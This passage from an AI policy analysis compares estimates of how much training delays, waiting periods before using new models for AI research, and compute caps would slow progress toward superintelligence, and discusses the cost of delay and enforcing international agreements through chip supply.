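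The gain is small because Anthropic's other research continues. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In the table, "superintelligence" means AI that greatly exceeds human abilities.

| Measure | Estimate by | What it delays | Estimated delay |
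|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before using new models for AI research | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
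| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | Larsen and Dean | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About 1 year |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so these estimates are not independent of one another. They all depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up research. Lifland made the generous assumption that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

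Delaying one training run by 42 days gains only about 5% to 7% of that time. Waiting periods gain much more because they apply to each new model. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait gains about 120 days. They say it doesn't gain more because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind the new one.

The six-week delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to improve security and monitoring before training starts. That might prevent an incident involving that model, even though the industry barely slows down.

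### Lost benefits and enforcement abroad

Delaying AI does some harm even if the delay works. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If that forecast is right, many people would die because of a year's delay. The harm depends on what the restriction covers. A ban on releases would keep useful models from patients and doctors, whereas Larsen and Dean's cap would leave existing models available and free more computing power for the people who use them.

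Restrictions in one country may also move development to another. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) counters that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods, so slower American progress would leave them less to learn from. This is plausible for companies following closely behind, but the effect would shrink as they caught up.

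Supporters of a longer slowdown therefore want an international agreement. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and Lifland thinks reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years. Belfield suggests enforcing such an agreement through the supply of chips. Many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on only one to three companies worldwide, so exporting countries could refuse to supply any state that did not inspect its own developers. The scheme would work less well if developers found ways to build dangerous models with far fewer chips.

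Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or even decades to build. Westover puts the American lead over China at several months.
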